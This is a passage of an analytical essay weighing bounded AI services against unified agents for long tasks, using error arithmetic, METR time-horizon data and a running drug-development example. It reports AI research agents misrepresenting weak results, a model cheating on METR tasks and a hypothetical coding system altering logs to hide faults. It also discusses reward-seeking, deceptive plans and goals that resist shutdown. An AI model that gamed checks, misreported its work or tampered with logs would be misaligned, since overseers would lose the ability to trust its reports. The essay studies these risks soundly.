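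The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like the authors' own. They dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding software, nearly all the same faults appeared. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, but bias is unlikely to explain faults this basic.

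These agents were close to the unified agent that critics of services have in mind, since each held the goal, the plan and the results of a whole project. They failed at the job, which shows that having everything in one place is not enough. Because they failed, they are not a counterexample to Drexler, but their failure does not show that services would have succeeded, since nobody gave the same questions to a divided system. The agents sent their drafts to separate AI reviewers, which identified many of the problems that the authors later raised. The agents added caveats to their papers in response but continued in the same direction.

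## Long tasks: how errors add up and how checking contains them

Long jobs can also fail without any error of judgment, because small slips accumulate. Suppose a service at the drug company works out the dosing schedule for a trial in 100 steps. Each step uses the result of the one before, and the service gets each step right 99 percent of the time. If a single slip spoils the schedule, and slips at different steps are independent of one another, the chance of a correct schedule is

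P = p^n = 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

where p is the chance of getting one step right and n is the number of steps. Nearly two schedules in three would be wrong. With 1,000 steps, only about one in 23,000 would be right.

Errors in real work are usually easier to recover from. A programmer who misspells a variable sees the program crash and corrects the spelling within a minute. The errors that ruin long jobs are mostly the ones nobody notices. Reliability therefore depends on how often errors happen and how soon somebody catches them. Dividing a job into services helps because each service delivers a result that someone can examine before the next one starts.

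### Checks along the way

The company could check the schedule only at the end and start again whenever it is wrong. This takes 1/0.366 attempts on average, or about 273 steps of work. It could instead divide the job into ten blocks of ten steps, check each block and repeat only the blocks that fail. Each block is right with probability 0.99^10, or 0.904, so it needs 1.106 attempts on average. The whole job then takes about 111 steps.

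Those figures assume a perfect check. Let q be the chance that a block is right and m the chance that the check misses a bad one. The company accepts a block if it is good, or if it is bad and the check misses it, so the share of accepted blocks that are good is

q / (q + m(1 − q)).

If the check misses one bad block in ten, 98.95 percent of accepted blocks are good, and all ten accepted blocks are good about 90 percent of the time.

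| Arrangement | Expected steps | Chance of a correct schedule |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no check | 100 | 37% |
| Perfect check at the end, restart on failure | 273 | 100% |
| Ten blocks, perfect checks | 111 | 100% |
| Ten blocks, checks miss one bad block in ten | 109 | 90% |
| Ten blocks, checks miss half of the bad blocks | 105 | 60% |

The weaker checks appear to take slightly less work because they send fewer blocks back to be redone. Their results are also less reliable when the work is harder. If each block were right only half the time, the check that misses one bad block in ten would yield a correct schedule 39 percent of the time, because many more bad blocks would reach it.

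Checks can also reject good work. If a check caught every bad block but also rejected one good block in ten, the job would take about 123 steps instead of 111, a modest increase. The damage is greater when the service responds to a mistaken rejection by changing a correct answer. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, notes that asking models to reconsider their answers can spoil correct ones, and recommends that evaluations of self-correction count spoiled answers as well as repaired errors.

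The table leaves out the work of checking. Checking by blocks takes about eleven checks on average, while checking at the end takes fewer than three. If every check takes the same amount of work, checking by blocks still takes less work overall as long as one check takes less work than about 19 steps. An automatic test is easily below that limit, but having a person read every block may not be.

A unified agent can also save its work after each block, run a test and go back to the last saved version if the test fails. The arithmetic supports Drexler's claim that long jobs do not require a unified agent, but it does not make services more efficient than one. Services are more efficient only if separate checkers catch errors that an agent would miss in its own work.

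### Errors that repeat themselves

Independence is a strong assumption, and dropping it can raise or lower the estimated success rate. Errors that cluster in a few runs spoil fewer schedules than the same number of errors spread evenly. Suppose one run in a hundred misreads the request and gets every step wrong, while all the others are perfect. The average step still succeeds 99 percent of the time, but 99 percent of the schedules are right instead of 37 percent.

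Now suppose the service always converts one unit of measurement wrongly, and each schedule needs this conversion exactly once. The average step again succeeds 99 percent of the time, but every schedule is wrong. A perfect check would reject the same block on every retry, because the service would repeat its mistake. Retrying only helps with errors that are partly due to chance. For other errors, the company needs a different service or a better instruction.

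A checker that runs on the same model as the worker, as Co-Scientist's reviewing agents do, may also get the conversion wrong and pass the bad schedule. A test that compares the schedule with known doses would be safer.

Errors can also cause more errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which researchers gave models the plan and the knowledge needed to carry it out. When models answered without reasoning first, earlier mistakes made later steps more likely to fail. When the model Qwen3 reasoned first, it stayed fairly accurate even at the hundredth turn. Where this effect occurs, catching an error early helps more than the simple formula implies.

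### Voting on each step

When a step has no easy test, the company can still run it several times separately and compare the answers. One method is to repeat the step until one answer has come up k more times than any other.

The chance that the right answer wins is easy to derive if there is only one wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and every wrong vote for a right one, gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Since this holds for every such pair, the right answer wins with probability

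1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At p = 0.99, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds in favor of the right answer by 99. A lead of three votes gives odds of about 970,000 to one, and a lead of four gives about 96 million to one.

Odds of 970,000 to one per step are still too low for a very long job. Over 1,048,575 steps, a lead of three votes would result in 1.08 errors on average, and the job would succeed about 34 percent of the time. A lead of four would raise that to about 99 percent. The method needs roughly k/(2p − 1) votes per step, so increasing the lead from three to four raises the number of votes per step from 3.1 to 4.1. With a lead of five, a billion-step job would succeed about 90 percent of the time.

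Voting is less attractive for short jobs with good tests. Requiring a lead of two votes at each step would get the 100-step dosing schedule right about 99 percent of the time, but it would take 204 votes, compared with 111 steps of work under perfect block checks.

Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. Otherwise, more voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If a model gets a step right only 40 percent of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer 23 percent of the time, and voting until one leads by ten picks it less than 2 percent of the time.

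### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method in a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Earlier experiments had found that leading language models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves), but almost never with many more disks.

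MAKER gives every move to a separate agent, which receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The agent returns its move and the resulting position, and both are passed to the next agent. Meyerson and colleagues left the full history out of each agent's input because models become less reliable as their input grows.

The system discards an answer if it is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. In the first few rounds of voting, the model's error rate was roughly one in a thousand for short answers but around one in ten for answers longer than about 700 tokens. Long answers were too rare to change the average much, but discarding them still helps because they often came from steps the model repeatedly got wrong, where a vote is most likely to pick a wrong answer.

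With the small model GPT-4.1 mini and a required lead of three votes, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives about a 99.9 percent chance of success, so the result was not luck. Most steps were settled quickly, but one took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. Any one of the million steps would have ruined the run if the model usually got it wrong.

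The run needed at least three answers per move, or more than three million calls to the model. Meyerson and colleagues kept the cost down by first estimating each model's error rate on a sample of moves. GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest projected cost of the commercial models they compared, although GPT-4.1 nano had cheaper tokens and o3-mini made fewer errors. They calculated that a more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it made no errors.

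Their analysis also favors the smallest possible steps. If each agent makes m moves before the vote, two agents agree only when all m moves match, and the number of answers needed for a given lead grows in proportion to 1/p^(m−1). At 99 percent accuracy per step, that factor is 2.7 for 100 moves and about 23,000 for 1,000. This growth comes from voting by exact match, and other checks avoid it. For example, a programmer can test a thousand lines of code by running them, without needing two agents to write identical code.

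MAKER's most important limit is that the researchers knew the division into steps in advance. They also supplied a strategy that works for any even number of disks, so the agents only had to apply it. Meyerson and colleagues say that they were testing execution rather than insight, and that nobody yet knows how many important problems can be divided like this. In a preliminary test, they had other agents propose and vote on the divisions. The results were promising, but the task was multiplying large numbers, which also has a well-known division into steps.

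The comparison with a single agent is also weaker than it appears, because Meyerson and colleagues did not let the models use tools. They acknowledge that a short program solves the puzzle, so a unified agent that could write and run code would not need three million calls. MAKER supports Drexler by showing that unreliable services can be combined into a reliable whole, but it does not show that a unified agent would have failed.

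### Single agents on longer tasks

Meyerson and colleagues present their approach as an alternative to building ever stronger models. Meanwhile, stronger models can now complete much longer tasks on their own. The usual measure of this progress is the 50 percent time horizon, introduced in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures task difficulty, not how far ahead a system plans.

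In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI agents attempt the same ones. They then fitted a curve for how each agent's success fell as the human time grew. An agent's time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50 percent, which was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues attribute this mainly to greater reliability, adapting to mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use.

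Progress has since sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. METR published its latest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

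The trend is more certain than the individual figures. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, largely because METR had few tasks that long. The latest set has longer tasks, but for most of them the time a human would need is an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make a model's horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

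Cheating can matter even more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these measurements robust. Cheating also affects the block checks, because a service that can cheat on them may pass every block without doing the work.

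These measurements are evidence against the view that long tasks need extreme division, but not against bounded services. METR gives each agent a defined task and limits its time and tokens, so an agent that finishes a week's worth of work is still a bounded agent service. It covers more of the job between checks. For the drug company, such an agent might replace a chain of ten services, leaving fewer handovers to arrange.

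METR also doesn't count a job as a long task just because it takes many hours in total. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could easily divide the problems among themselves. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Such work is much harder to divide than the Towers of Hanoi, and single agents are improving at it quickly.

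### Half-lives and small improvements

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, help explain why horizons can grow so fast. They studied execution apart from planning, and found that models failed at long tasks even with a correct plan in front of them. But they also pointed out that a small gain at each step greatly extends the length of task a model can finish. If p is the chance of success at each step, a model has an even chance of completing

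H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps without an error. At 99 percent per step, H is 69. At 99.9 percent it is 693, and at 99.99 percent it is 6,931. A test of single steps would barely register the last of these improvements, although it makes the model useful for jobs ten times as long.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in each successive minute of a task, as measured in human working time. Its success then declines like a radioactive substance:

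S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h, the half-life, is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. For o3's 110 minutes, this means about one fatal error per 159 minutes of human work. A 40-hour horizon would mean about one per 3,460 minutes.

The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to finish them more reliably. The 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing a 40-hour task would have an 80 percent chance of finishing a task of about 13 hours, and a 99 percent chance with one of about 35 minutes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports that METR measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at about 55 minutes for 50 percent and 20 minutes for 80 percent, close to the predicted 18. A company that needs 99 percent reliability would therefore still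 want checks within a week-long job, even if the agent can often finish it alone.

Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his later conclusion that hazard rates probably fall as a task goes on. It also reports curves fitted by another researcher, Hamilton, of the form

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the time scale and κ is 1 if the hazard is constant and below 1 if it falls. Hamilton's estimates of κ were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people.

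If the hazard falls, so that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets to know a job, services lose that advantage each time they hand over to a fresh agent. Suppose κ is 0.7 and one agent completes a 40-hour job half of the time. If ten fresh agents did four hours each, each would succeed 87 percent of the time, but all ten would succeed only 25 percent of the time. Perfect checks would more than make up for this loss. Repeating only the failed blocks would take about 46 hours of work on average, measured in human time, compared with 80 for repeating the whole job until it succeeded.

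The hazard may not actually fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that METR's curves cannot show that it does, because tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and nine hours on the rest. Among tasks still running, its average risk of failure is 29 percent in the first hour and under 8 percent in the tenth. The risk is constant within each task, but the average falls because the hard tasks tend to fail early and drop out.

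Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. METR usually makes six attempts at each task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded on all six attempts at only about one task in 64. Much of the variation in success therefore comes from differences between tasks. A retry is useful on the mixed third, but on the third where GPT-5 always fails, it would fail again, as with the unit conversion that goes wrong every time.

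Task length is an imperfect guide to difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but the relationship is irregular between 2 and 30 minutes, so doubling a task's length does not always make it harder by the same amount.

### Where good checks exist

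METR's original tasks are unusually easy to check because they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Work inside companies is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as described in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), examined how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Without human help, the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. By comparison, an agent with a 40-hour half-life on METR's kind of task should complete about 95 percent of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents did best at checking on training runs, succeeding 79 percent of the time, and failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

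In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such internal figures with forecasts based on METR's chart. According to Faisal's summary, the 80 percent horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while the forecasts were 33 and 41 times as long. Those forecasts are extrapolations, so the gap does not mean that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the work may have been impossible for anyone. Still, the gap is large enough to make it unsafe to assume that an agent will be as reliable on a company's ordinary work as on METR's tasks.

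The difference is greatest where it is hard to tell good work from bad. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. The staff judged none of the evaluations useful, although Faisal notes that Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the standard, which models a year earlier had clearly missed.

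Bounded services can therefore do a long task reliably if someone can specify its steps and check the results. The dosing schedule qualifies, and so does screening ten thousand compounds for toxicity, provided that the company tests the predictor on compounds whose effects it already knows. Large software projects can qualify too. Cotra mentions agents that built a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), projects that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but the jobs were very well specified, and programmers can test a compiler by giving it programs to translate.

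Nobody has to list every step in advance. In a debugging job, an agent can choose each repair based on the result of the last one, as long as tests show whether each repair worked. The company can treat the whole search as one bounded service and check the finished program.

The choice of protein for the liver programme is harder to check. It may take an afternoon to make, but the only decisive test is a clinical trial that ends years later. Ten votes from the same model would mostly reflect the same assumptions, and ten intermediate checks would show only that each step followed from the one before. A unified agent would also have to wait for the trial to learn whether the choice was right.

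## Long projects: what keeps the plan and the goal

Checks can show that each step of the liver programme is correct, but not that the steps still serve the company's original purpose. Nobody can plan every step of a three-year programme in advance, because most steps depend on results that don't exist yet. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) makes the related point that problem-solving in general requires understanding the goal and also identifying and starting the plans and subgoals that lead to a result. A unified agent would carry the purpose from each plan to the next. Critics of Drexler doubt that services could do the same without one of them becoming an agent.

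### A coordinator that runs for years

Ngo accepted that training can keep many services bounded. A translation system, for example, is scored on one passage and starts afresh on the next. He was much less sure about the coordinating service. To direct other services on a large scale, it would need superhuman planning and broad knowledge of the world. It would probably also need very long episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task, from the start to the final score).

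Suppose the company trained its coordinator in week-long episodes. Training would reward the coordinator for how the programme looked at the end of each week, so it might keep postponing a slow but essential toxicity study. If each episode instead lasted until a regulator approved the drug, training would reward results years away. The coordinator would then have a long-term aim, the knowledge to pursue it and access to every other service, which are most of the defining features of the agent it was supposed to replace.

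Shah replied, as Ngo had expected, that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services, and agreed that the question was then how well it could compete. He said that if it developed long-term goals anyway, people could still monitor which services it called for which tasks and limit the information each service received, but he accepted that some danger would remain.

*Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) describes how businesses might stop limiting their AI systems. An AI system that runs one company, with a limit on what it spends developing new abilities, already fits the idea of a service only loosely. An owner who wants a larger empire cannot manage every company in it, so he invests in many and tends to reward them for maximizing the value of their future profits. He no longer tries hard to predict what they spend on research. In this example, the owner stops setting a limit even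 though the companies could do the work within one.

### Keeping the goal in a document

Drexler writes in *Role Architectures* that "proposing long-term plans can be a short-term episodic task." A planner can spend an hour on a three-year plan and then stop. In what he calls an open agency, people give the goal to several models, which return different plans. Other systems criticize the plans, people choose one, and agents with schedules and budgets carry out its early steps. Monitoring systems then provide the evidence for revising the plan. He thinks this suits jobs such as developing a drug, but accepts that a unitary agent may be efficient and harmless for narrow tasks that require fast decisions, such as driving.

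The liver programme could work this way with three documents. The goal fills one page, and only the company's directors can change it. The plan lists the coming steps, the reason for each and the results that would change it. The log records every result and decision, and nobody can delete an entry. Once a month, a fresh run of a language model reads all three and drafts a new plan. A different company's model checks the draft for faults, and the programme's director approves or rejects it. Bounded services then do the month's work and add their results to the log.

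The planning services need to read the original goal each time they revise the plan. Suppose each planner read only the previous plan and had a 2 percent chance of dropping any given requirement. The chance that a requirement survived 24 monthly revisions would be 0.98^24, or about 62 percent. If every planner also reads the goal, it can restore requirements that earlier planners dropped.

A unified agent would need records too, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An agent that worked for three years would have to write notes and resume from them many times. Both arrangements would then consist of short runs connected by records, and would differ mainly in who can edit the goal and whether people can read the notes. Drexler wants stored information to describe identifiable things, so that people can audit where it came from and how the system uses it.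 He concedes that this may reduce capability somewhat. For example, an agent's notes might preserve a vague pattern in how one laboratory's cells behave, which nobody would think to enter in a log.

A critic in the discussion of *The Open Agency Model* correctly objected that developers could also give unitary agents limits on time and money. The case for the documents therefore depends on whether they preserve the project's purpose as well as one agent would, at a similar cost.

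### Three revisions of one plan

Suppose the goal page asks for a drug that slows liver scarring, is safe for people over 65 and can be taken at home.

In month 4, the planner finds that scarring takes half a year to measure in animals. It proposes measuring a blood protein that usually rises with scarring instead, and the director agrees. By month 9, several plans have listed "lower the blood protein" as the aim of the chemistry work. The services have found a compound that stops the liver from releasing the protein, but the scarring continues. Every service did its job, but lowering the protein had replaced reducing scarring as the goal. The plan could have prevented this by stating what the protein stood for and setting a date to compare it with real tissue.

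In month 11, the best remaining compound turns out to work only as a hospital infusion. The requirement that patients take the drug at home looks like a matter of convenience, so the planner suggests dropping it. The directors had included it because many of the patients they hoped to reach live hours from a hospital, but nobody wrote that down. If those directors have left, reviewers may agree to a drug that many of the intended patients cannot use.

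By month 20, the log is too long to read in one run, so a service summarizes it. The summary omits a test from month 3 in which cells from two older donors died, because the laboratory blamed contamination at the time. The new plan is to enrol people over 65 without repeating that test. A critic that searched the full log for older donors could find the test, but only if a person or another service requested that search.

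A unified agent might have avoided the mistake in month 11 if it had heard the directors' original discussion and kept a note of it. It would have had no obvious advantage in month 4, since a single system can also mistake a measurement for the thing it measures, and its notes could have omitted the dead cells. Another weakness of the documents is that each month's planner is asked to improve the plan and may never consider whether the programme should end. The company can order a separate review of that question, perhaps twice a year, from a service that doesn't help write the plan.

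### Harmful steps from a bounded planner

Human review is also the main protection against the danger Wei Dai described, that a planner that runs for an hour and then stops can still return a plan that deceives people. The planner doesn't need a lasting goal for this, because the plan remains after the planner stops. In the liver programme, a plan might include buying every available donor sample, which would speed up the company's tests and stop other laboratories' research. A purchasing service could complete each order within its budget without modelling the orders' combined effect.

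Shah expected such subgoals to be easier to deal with in a plan than in a planner. He also argued that they would arise only if people told the planner to maximize some outcome, and that people could instead ask for a plan that interpreted the request pragmatically. He admitted that he couldn't really say why the problem seemed easier in a plan.

Nate Soares, whose cancer example Drexler had criticized, argued that nobody can write a complete plan for a large and unpredictable project. Even in chess, a program cannot list all its moves at the start, because the right move depends on the opponent's replies. A research plan has to contain instructions such as "study the results and decide what to do", and the system that follows them makes the choices that matter. So a reviewer could approve every line of the liver plan and still not know what would happen if a regulator objected in month 30.

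Monthly planning reduces this problem, since the director has to approve only the next few steps and can see how the last ones turned out. It works less well against harm that builds up slowly. Each month's purchase of donor samples looks reasonable on its own, so someone has to compare the month's orders with the total supply.

### Does finishing long tasks require wanting something?

Soares has a more general argument that would affect both services and agents. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he says a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition is about behavior, and he makes no claim about feelings. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might start to say it does if it threw out the oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

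His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Long tasks in the real world meet obstacles that nobody can foresee.
2. A system that changed its target at each obstacle would rarely finish.
3. A system that does finish must keep returning to some target.
4. Returning to a target in this way is what wanting means.

Soares adds, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers intended. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good food and friendship, and they invented birth control. A system trained on long tasks might likewise pursue something that was only correlated with success in training. If its developers then tried to shut it down, they would be an obstacle to that goal.

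Critics mostly accepted that agents adapt to obstacles but denied that this kind of wanting should worry people. An alignment researcher replied that a language model asked how to achieve X will find ways around obstacles to X, and will do the same for Y if asked about Y, so its user can change its goal by changing the request. The usual arguments about dangerous AI depend on a system whose aims people cannot control or test. Another critic imagined a six-month project in which a person rates each hour of an AI's work by how much it seems to help the project. Training on these ratings might produce a system that pursues the next rating and has no goal for what happens after six months, but it might also perform worse than one trained on the final result.

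In the discussion under the post, a defender of Soares answered that wanting is a matter of degree, and that language models already want things to some extent when developers train and equip them as agents. On this view, how far people can control those wants is a separate question. A later review on the same page calls Soares's main point correct but familiar, and mentions several ways long tasks might still be safe. For example, a system could want to finish a project but want more strongly to act with integrity.

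The three documents fit Soares's definition of wanting surprisingly well. If a compound fails, the next planner reads the goal and proposes another, so the arrangement keeps returning to its target and, in his sense, wants a liver drug. But that want depends on a written goal that the directors can rewrite or withdraw. Soares's argument shows that something must preserve the target over a long project, but not that it must be inside one AI system. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, traces the contrary intuition to the fact that every intelligence people knew before AI came from biological evolution.

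Agents that finish a week's worth of human work are some evidence for both Soares and his critics. They recover from failed steps, as Soares would expect, and they generally stop when the task is done, as his critics would expect. But some cheat on their tests, so a system can keep pursuing a goal slightly different from the one its users meant.

### Short-term AI under human strategy

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) argue that most of AI's power will come from systems with short-term goals. They call a goal short-term if it yields a product people can judge on its merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A company's ten-year strategy is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over a competitor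 with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

Barak and Edelman's main reason is that greater intelligence helps less as the future becomes harder to predict. Elaborate weather models beat simple rules over a few days, but their advantage shrinks over longer periods. Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, where chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors averaged about 1.2. They argue that if long-term decisions rewarded this kind of ability most, the executives should have scored higher than the doctors.

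They add that long projects are hard to train on. As with the dosing schedule, each extra step lowers the chance of reaching the end, so a system rewarded only for finishing would learn very little. Developers will therefore train many powerful systems on short tasks, even if people use them in long projects.

They also doubt that a system would learn much more on the job, since training gives it far more text than a worker reads in a career. At their estimate of about 2 million tokens a year, a worker would need half a million years (they write 5 million) to take in a trillion tokens. But none of that text would be about this company's liver programme, so a fresh service would have to learn about it from the log.

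An alignment researcher replying to the essay agreed that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined work, but found the Swedish data unconvincing. He argued that executives need experience as well as intelligence and that companies choose them imperfectly, so their scores are weak evidence of how much intelligence helps with planning. He also saw no good examples of extracting a powerful short-term system from one with long-term goals, which Barak and Edelman had suggested might be possible. Another reader questioned the essay's division of jobs because scientists also follow long programmes. For instance, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture well before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

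The alignment researcher's most important objection was that long-term goals could appear even if nobody needed them for planning. Suppose a company rewards a coding system for how well its software performs in the first hour. The system might learn to hide faults by altering the logs. When the company discovers this weeks later, it penalizes the behavior in further training. The system may learn to leave the logs alone, or it may learn to alter them only in ways that nobody will ever discover. In the second case, it would have a goal that extends beyond the first hour.

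This could happen by selection alone. In the researcher's example, 5 percent of AI systems have long-term goals and behave well for now, while the other 95 percent take short-term opportunities to cheat. If each round of delayed checks removed half of the cheating systems, the systems with long-term goals would make up 63 percent of those left after five rounds. The researcher guessed at about a 40 percent chance of serious trouble from tampering if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

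Barak and Edelman's side answered that a company could give separate systems separate measurable jobs, such as writing code and finding bugs, and stop training them once they were in use. They also argued that companies would have reason to deal with tampering because it would cost them money. The researcher expected companies to divide work this way but doubted that people could judge between AI experts who knew far more than the people judging them.

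This exchange supports Drexler's view of value more than his view of safety. The researcher argued only that a company might get a system with long-term goals by accident, not that it needs one to plan well. In the liver programme, an accidental long-term goal would be a drawback of using services, and people would have to include it when comparing services with a unified agent.

### Running a shop

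Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in 2025, tests whether a single agent can keep a simple business going. The agent orders stock for a simulated vending machine, sets prices and pays a daily fee. It can keep notes, because the full record soon becomes too long for the model to read. The best models in the original test usually made a profit, but every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders or kept pursuing irrelevant complaints, and they seldom recovered. The failures had no clear connection to when the record became too long, so running out of space was probably not the main cause.

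A second version, released later in 2025, runs for a simulated year and scores the final bank balance. Newer models stayed profitable for the whole year. The agent has no target balance, but the test has an end date, so it measures persistence toward a deadline and cannot show any benefit from a goal that continues afterwards. The test also did not compare the agent with a service that started fresh each month and read the accounts.

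In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. During the first phase, in 2025, the agent lost money and sold some goods below cost. After customers persuaded it that its staff discounts made no sense, it announced that it would end them. It brought them back within days, even though it had the purpose, the plan and the records all in one place.

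The second phase used newer models and better tools, and the shop did much better. Anthropic found that making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, was among the most useful changes. A separate AI manager helped little. The shop's improvement is only modest evidence for keeping decisions in written rules, because the models improved at the same time. It also may not apply to the liver programme, which could follow a mistaken aim for a year before any result revealed it, whereas a bad price shows up in a shop's accounts within days.

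### What varied training favors

Developers now train models by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, rewarding answers that score well. This training could give a model habits that it brings to every role in a long project, regardless of what is written on the goal page.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how training can spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. They arrive at the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

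change in a trait's share = Cov(w, z) / mean(w),

where z is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, w is how strongly training favors that answer, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. Suppose a model drafts 100 project plans, and 20 of them promise early results. The grader accepts 15 of those 20, and 40 of the other 80. If training kept only the accepted plans, the share promising early results would rise from 20 percent to 15/55, or 27 percent, even if the grader never meant to reward such promises. In Soubki and colleagues' experiments, estimates from their equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models.

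Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a similar framework. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

A simplified calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose each kind of task has its own useful trick, while working out what the grader wants helps with every kind but starts out a thousand times rarer than any trick. Suppose also that a strategy becomes e^8, or about 3,000, times more common if it helps throughout training. With one kind of task, both strategies grow equally and the trick stays a thousand times more common. With ten kinds, each trick helps in only a tenth of training and becomes e^0.8, or about 2.2, times more common. Working out what the grader wants still helps throughout, so it ends up about a third more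 common than any single trick. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even when it starts out very rare.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught each that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model, but did not find it. The two models were trained differently, so the effect may depend on the training.

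Even a strong tendency to seek reward would not amount to a lasting goal, because a model could try to please the grader of each task and care about nothing after the task ended. These studies also do not measure whether a system with a lasting goal does better work. They are more relevant to the monthly plans, because a model that learned to satisfy graders might write whatever plan the director was most likely to approve. If the director looked mainly at the blood protein, the model would keep writing plans to lower it, and a critic built on a similarly trained model might approve them for the same reason.

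## Adapting to conditions nobody trained for

The liver programme's monthly plans also assume that the services can handle unexpected changes during the month. Suppose a supplier changes the plastic in the laboratory's culture dishes, and the new plastic absorbs some of each compound. The cells then receive smaller doses than the records show, so every compound looks safer than it is. The service that interprets the tests learned from results in the old dishes, and its developers don't know about the change. A system that learns as it works might notice the odd results, test a few familiar compounds and correct its readings within a week. A service that improves only when its developers release an upgrade would keep making the same mistake until the next release.

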